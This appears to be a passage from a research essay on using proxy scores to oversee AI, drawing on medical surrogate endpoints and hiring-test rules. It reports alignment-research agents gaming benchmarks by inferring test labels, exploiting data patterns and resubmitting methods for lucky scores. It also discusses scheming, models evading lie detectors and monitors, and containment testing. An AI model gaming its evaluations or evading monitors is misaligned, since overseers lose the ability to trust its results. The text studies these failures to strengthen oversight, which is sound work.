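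The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

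A production trial went wrong in a similar way. Wen and colleagues tried a method that estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained student leans towards one answer. The method then trains the student on the corrected labels. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They explain that the untrained student's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they asked for an immediate choice between A and B without letting the model reason first.

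Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it on the chat data, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method. Still, in both failures, the method depended on the student model already making useful predictions, which it didn't do in the new setting. A developer could test for this with a small set of correct labels before a full training run.

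The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the supervisor. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right, or ran the programs. Some inferred test labels from small changes in their scores. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns from the data, but they had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught.

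The usual safeguard, a test set of harder or different questions, did not expose the shortcuts on mathematics and code because the same patterns also held in the test set. Shared prompt templates create a similar problem in some tests of lie detectors.

### Ten failures and several tests

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a follow-up on ten kinds of bad behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (earlier titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor.

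The score resembles PGR, but its upper end is a perfect benchmark result:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{untrained model}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{untrained model}}$$

The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is only 32%. If a method makes no improvement on any one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero.

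The researchers then tried the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

| Failure | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | What the unseen benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools |
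| Jailbreaks (tricks to get harmful help) | 67% | A different family of tricks |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Consistency of summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

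The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. Gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Three teams each used a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on the tests they had not optimised for. These results are better evidence for using several benchmarks than the success of the main runs, because the researchers changed the number of benchmarks and kept the rest of the setup much the same.

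Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer recover test labels one at a time. A new monitor read their code before each run, and a new check afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported winner.

The safeguard against damaging the model's other abilities was weaker. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly reduced scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why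 all ten scores fell.

### How independent the audits are

The researchers also audited models trained with the winning methods using Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

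Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for two failures. This is a small version of the trial-level comparison used in medicine, with training methods in place of drugs and audit results in place of patient outcomes.

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
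| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

All the ranked methods had improved every scored benchmark, yet the lowest-ranked deception method made the model behave significantly worse in the audit than no training did. If the audit is right, this is an example of the surrogate paradox. Larger benchmark gains went with better audit results up to about the middle of the ranking. Above that, the benchmarks barely distinguished one method from another. The small models may have reached their limit, further benchmark gains may have brought no more benefit, or the benefit may still have been growing too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure.

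In a separate sycophancy run, the researchers accepted only unusual ideas. The winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the original run's winner but did worse in the audit, where it barely beat the untrained model. So the benchmarks are useful for discarding poor methods but not for choosing among good ones.

The audits were a real check in these experiments because the agents never saw the results and the researchers didn't use them to pick the winners. But the audits were only partly independent of the benchmarks. The researchers instructed the auditing model to invent new scenarios but look for the same behaviour that the benchmarks measured, so an error in how they defined deception would affect both the audits and the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, while other Claude models proposed the methods and checked them for cheating. If Claude models tend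 to overlook the same fault, none of these steps would reveal it.

The audit was no longer an independent check once the agents optimised it directly, which they did for a week on two larger open models. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, which makes it less helpful, so the researchers rejected versions that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another version scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it and every version that scored between the two because they refused too many harmless requests.

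The trial on a production-grade model also used the audit as its target. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

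That is an impressive result for so little data, and the researchers again rejected versions that refused too much or recognised more often that they were being tested. But the 65% is the best score from more than 50 attempts, measured on the same test used to choose among them, so it is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

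The August result also does not show that the agents had overcome the problem with Sonnet 4. In April, the researchers moved a method found on small models to a production model, whereas in August the agent searched on the production model itself, so no method had to transfer. The goal had also changed, from finding a general way to supervise stronger models to reducing particular behaviours that people already knew how to measure.

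### When the proxies share a flaw

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) that this kind of research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps establish that the next is safe. The plan's final product is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

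Measuring the true outcome would mean putting a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and waiting to see what it does, which is unsafe. Researchers must therefore use proxies, including honesty tests and probes like the lie detectors, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they want to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically unreliable on such questions. If they are right, training agents to satisfy human reviewers would remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Training agents on easier tasks instead would depend on the same kind of uncertain transfer already seen between mathematics and conversation.

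Their second concern is that the errors are correlated. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents that share training data and methods are more likely to make the same errors, which are harder to spot when many papers agree. Bowkis and colleagues mention PGR as a measure that people designed and agents now optimise. They expect agents to eventually design such measures themselves, and a flaw in one could then affect all the research that relies on it.

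In most sciences, later experiments correct mistakes like these, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The first version of the August report argued that its problem was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and decided what counted as a failure.

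The experiments do support the narrower claim that when people can define a behaviour and provoke it on demand, feedback can arrive within days and mistakes do little harm. Without deploying an unsafe model, the researchers found that a method didn't help Sonnet 4, that gains on a single benchmark didn't generalize, and that high audit scores could come from needless refusals. Agents can therefore usefully search for fixes, provided that people keep some tests out of the search.

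This reply doesn't cover the overall assessment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. None of the experiments tested whether people or agents could combine such results into a reliable estimate of whether a model is scheming. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating may not hold for future agents.

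One proposal from Bowkis and colleagues is to give agents the early notes and code from alignment projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, then compare the agents' conclusions with what the projects found. This would at least give researchers a known outcome to check against.

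## What the cases share, and criteria for borrowing a signal

The table collects the main cases in which people used a proxy outside the setting where it had seemed to work.

| Proxy | Source setting | Target setting | What changed | Did it hold? | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heartbeats | Heart-attack survivors in general | Survivors on encainide or flecainide | A drug suppressed the beats | No | A trial counted deaths |
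| CD4 count | Antiretrovirals | Interleukin-2 | How the count rose | Barely, if at all | Two seven-year trials counted illnesses and deaths |
| Bone density | Untreated patients | Fluoride | The bone material itself | No | Controlled trials counted fractures |
| Bone density | Mostly antiresorptives | Bone-building drugs | How the drug works | Yes, so far | Researchers pooled old trials |
| Minimal residual disease | Earlier myeloma treatments | Venetoclax | Extra early deaths, many from infection | For progression, not for survival | The trial kept counting deaths |
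| Offline failure rate | One Nubank support agent | Nubank's other agents | Product, judge and starting point | In direction, not in size | Live tests measured satisfaction |
| Software tests | Human code that maintainers also read | Agents' code, with no other check | Author and review | Partly | Maintainers reviewed patches that had passed |
| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Subject | Yes, in a small experiment | The problems had known answers |
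| Lie detectors | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training | Cause and subject of the lie | Mostly not | Researchers built models with known hidden behaviours |
| Benchmark score of a training method | Small open models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model and data | No | Researchers tried the method in production |

This table can't be used to estimate how often borrowed proxies fail, because it includes only cases where someone measured the true outcome or something close to it, and people are more likely to do that when they already doubt the proxy. In most of the failures, the measurement itself was accurate, but the new drug or agent had produced the score in a different way from earlier ones.

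Medicine is an imperfect guide to AI. Companies and doctors choose drugs that improve the proxy, but choosing a drug doesn't change the molecule. Training changes an agent in whatever way raises its score, so training can undermine the evidence that justified using the score.

AI developers could check whether a proxy carries over to a new setting far more often than drug companies can, because AI experiments are often much easier to repeat. A developer can restore an old copy of a model, run it and the new one on the same thousand tasks, or plant a fault. The SABRE bone density project took about twelve years, while a large online platform runs thousands of A/B tests a year.

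### Two rulebooks for borrowed measurements

Employers have been borrowing proxies for decades. A hiring test is a proxy for how well someone will do a job, and many employers are too small to check the test on their own staff. In 1978 four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines generally require an employer whose test disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group to show that the test is valid, for example by showing that scores predict important parts of job performance.

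Section 7 lets the employer rely on someone else's study instead, under two conditions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The study must clearly show that the test is valid, and the employer must analyse both jobs to establish that workers in them perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". The matching rules that the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (2012) applies to government contractors also require the study to have checked the test's fairness for each group that matters to the borrower.

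A company could therefore borrow a test validated on call-centre staff who resolve billing disputes only if its own staff mainly do the same work, even if they share a job title. If nobody can observe the work behaviours, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000) allows the company to compare what the workers produce and to use other relevant research. AI developers would often need that option, because they can't fully observe how an agent reaches its answer.

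The Guidelines also make the evidence required depend on how a test is used. If ranking applicants by score disadvantages a group more than setting a pass mark does, an employer may need stronger evidence to rank them. Even a validated test may stay in use only until it is due for a review "for currency", an early version of an expiry date.

The rules have a weakness as a model for AI because they accept a correlation between test scores and performance across individual people, known in medicine as individual-level association. That may be enough for choosing among applicants, because the test doesn't change them much, but it isn't enough for training, which changes the agent.

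The Guidelines may also soon disappear. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that they are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results alone, which pushes employers towards decisions based on race. It also called the rules on validation studies unlawful and said the law should presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related.

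The opinion acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says it doesn't amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims. But National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC had included repeal in its published plans, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires employment practices to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The dispute is about when employers can be legally required to provide evidence, and whatever the courts decide, a test validated on one kind of work can still fail on another.

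*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* is a newer, 11-item checklist of what medical researchers should disclose when a trial's main outcome is a proxy. They should name the true outcome and cite evidence that the proxy is valid for this kind of treatment and patient, or say that there is none. They should also explain whether they chose the trial's size to detect the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a benefit, whether the trial could have revealed the treatment's harms, and how they plan to check the true outcome.

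One of its model answers concerns renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves near the kidneys. The answer cites an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, which found that larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in cardiovascular disease and deaths. It then adds that researchers still need to establish whether this holds when a procedure lowers the pressure instead of a drug. An AI developer could likewise cite a score's validation on an older AI model and add that researchers still need to establish whether it holds for the new one.

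The checklist makes borrowing visible but doesn't prevent it, since researchers can comply by stating that they have no evidence that the proxy is valid. Even that would improve on past practice, because only 37 of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a proxy as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid. The checklist also asks researchers to say whether they told participants that the trial would measure a proxy, and its developers couldn't find a published trial that had done this well.

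### Nine criteria

The cases and the two rulebooks suggest nine criteria for borrowing an oversight signal.

1. Someone has named the true outcome and can measure it at least sometimes. In the Upworthy test, a score for clarity was almost useless for predicting clicks.
2. The evidence covers the effects of past changes, as well as agreement between the score and experts on single outputs. In relapsed myeloma, residual cancer predicted individual patients' progress well, but in the few trials available it was almost no guide to which treatment would do better.
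3. The new change belongs to the same intervention class as the past ones. A second measurement can often test this early. Viral load would have distinguished interleukin-2 from antiretrovirals, and strength tests on animal bones would have distinguished fluoride from other osteoporosis drugs.
4. The gain in the score is above a threshold effect calculated from past changes. Fluoride's huge gain in bone density shows that this is worthless if the new change belongs to a different class.
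5. Someone measures harms separately. Odanacatib prevented fractures, as its density gain predicted, but only a large trial revealed the strokes.
6. The judge is equally accurate on the old and new systems. In the support-agent example, a small difference in accuracy made a better agent look worse. People therefore need to grade samples from both.
7. Someone has tested the score under at least as much optimisation pressure as it will face. A penalty for long answers did what it was meant to do, but training with it also made a model more confident and less accurate.
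8. People audit a random sample of the decisions that the score settles alone. If they review only the outputs that the score flags, they can't find the faults it misses.
9. The approval has an expiry date. It should lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the developer changes the model, the judge, the agent's tools or the amount of human review. In simulated cancer trials, a change in later treatment was enough to alter what a delay in progression meant for survival.

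Few AI developers could meet all nine criteria today. Evidence about past changes is the hardest to get, because it requires records of both the score and the true outcome for dozens of changes. Large online companies have such records, but alignment researchers have far fewer. A developer without this evidence may still be able to use the signal in a role where its mistakes do less damage.

### Monitor, release gate or training reward

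A monitor that refers suspicious actions to a person can be useful even if it misses most of them. The developer needs to know what the monitor is designed to detect, how often it raises false alarms and roughly how much it misses. Knowing this is enough only if nobody relaxes or delays another safeguard because of the monitor, as doctors in the Concorde trial delayed pneumonia prevention for patients with higher CD4 counts. If people let an agent act unsupervised because a monitor has raised no alarms, they are using the monitor as a release gate, and it needs the same evidence as any other release gate.

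A release gate replaces a decision that people would otherwise make case by case. It therefore needs evidence from past changes, a threshold, separate checks for harm, equal judge accuracy and random audits. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, provisional approval may be reasonable, much as the FDA accepts a middle-grade surrogate for accelerated approval. The developer must then run the confirming test and be willing to withdraw the system.

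A training reward needs all of this and must also survive optimisation pressure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a simple model to explain why that is difficult. Applied to a coding agent, it works like this. Let $x$ be how well the agent's code does on tests and $y$ how easy the code is to maintain, and suppose that the true value of the work is $x + y$. The reward measures only $x$. Effort is limited, so that:

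$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20$$

Training that raises $x$ as far as possible ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of 4.25. That is slightly better than the total of 4 for an agent that started at $x = y = 2$, but much worse than the total of 6 for one that started at $x = y = 3$. Training can do more harm when the agent already does the unmeasured part of the work well.

If everything competes for the same limited resources, maximising a proxy eventually drives whatever it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth notes that this result doesn't establish how soon the damage begins. A developer could stop training when the true value starts to fall, but Neth points out that people often can't tell when that happens, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

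### Training on a proxy or holding it back

People who work on alignment disagree about whether to train a model on a good signal or hold the signal back as a test. Training on it may produce a better model, but passing the test then proves less. Bayes' rule gives the trade-off:

$$\text{odds of a good model after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}$$

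Suppose a training method produces honest models half the time, and a lie detector passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. A pass raises the odds that a model is honest from 1:1 to 9:1, or a 90% chance. Now suppose the developer instead trains models against the detector, and every honest model passes, but so do 80% of the dishonest ones, which have learned to evade it. The chance that a passing model is honest then depends on how many more models the training makes honest.

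| Use of the detector | Honest before the test | Models that pass | Honest, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Trained on, smaller improvement | 80% | 96% | 83% |
| Trained on, larger improvement | 95% | 99% | 96% |

Neither policy is always better. Training on the detector is worthwhile if the increase in honest models outweighs the damage to the test. It is also cheaper, because a developer who holds the detector back must discard half the models in this example, and a large training run may cost too much to repeat.

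However, a developer who trains on the detector can't easily tell how much honesty has improved. Nearly every model passes in both of the lower rows, so the detector can no longer distinguish them. The developer needs another test that wasn't used in training.

Holding a test back doesn't protect it indefinitely either, because a developer who keeps training new models until one passes is also selecting for models that pass it. Each failure suggests that the method rarely produces honest models, so an eventual pass warrants less confidence than the 90% in the table.

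The sensible compromise is to train on some signals and hold back others of a different kind. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this into a formal method. It describes the intended behaviour as a large set of requirements, each with its own test data and pass mark. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another rare hazards, so smoother driving on a clear road can't compensate for hitting obstacles. The developer trains on some requirements, then measures how much worse the finished model does on new ones.

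Their simplest guarantee needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples to estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where the worst possible violation scores 1. A second method needs fewer examples when the estimate has to be very precise. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can draw requirements at random from a collection that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing such requirements is still an open problem.

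### A code-review score for data analysis

Suppose a company uses a language model to review code changes, and its verdicts have matched maintainers' verdicts well. The company wants to use the model's scores to supervise agents that analyse data, since they also write code. One agent has to find out whether a price rise drove customers away. It writes tidy, working code that excludes every customer with incomplete records, most of whom had left. The model gives the code a high score, even though excluding those customers led the agent to the wrong conclusion.

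The true outcome could be whether an experienced analyst, given the raw data but not the agent's answer, reaches a conclusion that leads to the same decision. The Guidelines require an analysis of both jobs, which shows that little of the old evidence applies. Both jobs involve writing code that works, but a data analyst must also choose the right data, make a fair comparison and interpret the result.

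Say the judge passes 90% of outputs whose code is sound and 10% of those whose code is faulty, for both kinds of work.

| Per 100 outputs | Code changes | Data analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty code | 20 | 10 |
| Sound code but faulty reasoning | 0 | 10 |
| Sound outputs that pass | 72 | 72 |
| Faulty outputs that pass | 2 | 10 |
| Share of passing outputs that are faulty | 2.7% | 12.2% |

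The judge recognises bad code as well as it did before, yet the share of approved work that is wrong has more than quadrupled.

The company should therefore first use the score to monitor for faulty code while analysts keep reviewing every result. Their verdicts will show how each change to the agent affects the score and the true outcome. The company also needs a separate check on the choice of data and the reasoning, with its own pass mark. It should not train the agents on the code score yet, because that would reward tidy code whether or not the conclusion was right.

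If the company later lets these checks approve analyses without human review, it should audit a random sample of the approved ones. When a share $p$ of them are wrong, the chance that $n$ audits find no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty audits without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 audits without a failure. If each audit takes an analyst half a day, 60 audits take 30 working days and 299 take about 150.

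One failure in 60 audits raises the bound to 7.7%. If the auditors miss one fault in five, the bound is 6.1% even when they find no failures. The company also can't count on a clean result, because if 2.7% of approved analyses were wrong, as with the code changes, 60 audits would find no failures only 19% of the time. To allow for three failures and still get a bound of about 5%, the company would need 153 audits.

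The company has to fix the number of audits in advance and count every batch. Suppose it audits 60 analyses a month and the true failure rate is 5%. Over a year, there is a 43% chance that at least one month's batch will show no failures, so reporting only the best month could easily mislead the company. It also can't combine audits of different versions of the agent without assuming that they fail equally often. If it spreads 60 audits evenly over three versions and finds no failures, it can bound each version's failure rate only at about 14%.

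### Outcomes that nobody can safely observe

The criteria assume that someone can measure the true outcome at least sometimes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this would be unsafe for the worst failures. Audits are of limited help when failures are very rare, because ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits without a failure, and the first failure could be a catastrophe. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity could also pass every audit.

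Researchers can study a safer substitute, such as a model with a hidden goal they planted or a simulated chance to do harm. Medical researchers also accept a substitute when they judge anthrax vaccines by antibodies. But a capable model might detect that it is being tested, which a vaccine can't do. The lie detectors also did much worse when the lies came from training instead of instructions, so even a careful substitute may differ from the real thing in a way that matters.

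Developers can also change the claim they need to support. If they can't show that an agent would never sabotage a power station, they can try to show that it has no access to one. They can test this by telling an agent to break out of a copy of the system where success does no harm, or by having a human team attack the copy. This is the most promising reply, because people can observe the outcome and the safeguard doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. It still assumes that the real agent is no better at breaking out than the test agent and the human team. Denying access also rules out many jobs, since an agent with no access to a power station can't help run it.

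A proxy that is too weak to justify approving an agent may still be good enough to justify stopping one. If a model fails an honesty test, the developer can delay its release and investigate, and if the failure was a false alarm, only time is lost. A pass is much weaker evidence because a dangerous model might also pass.

Sometimes no substitute will be close enough, and no containment strong enough, to justify approving the agent based on the score. The developer may deploy the agent anyway, because delay has drawbacks and competitors may not wait. But it would be accepting an unmeasured risk, and it shouldn't present the score as evidence that the risk is low.
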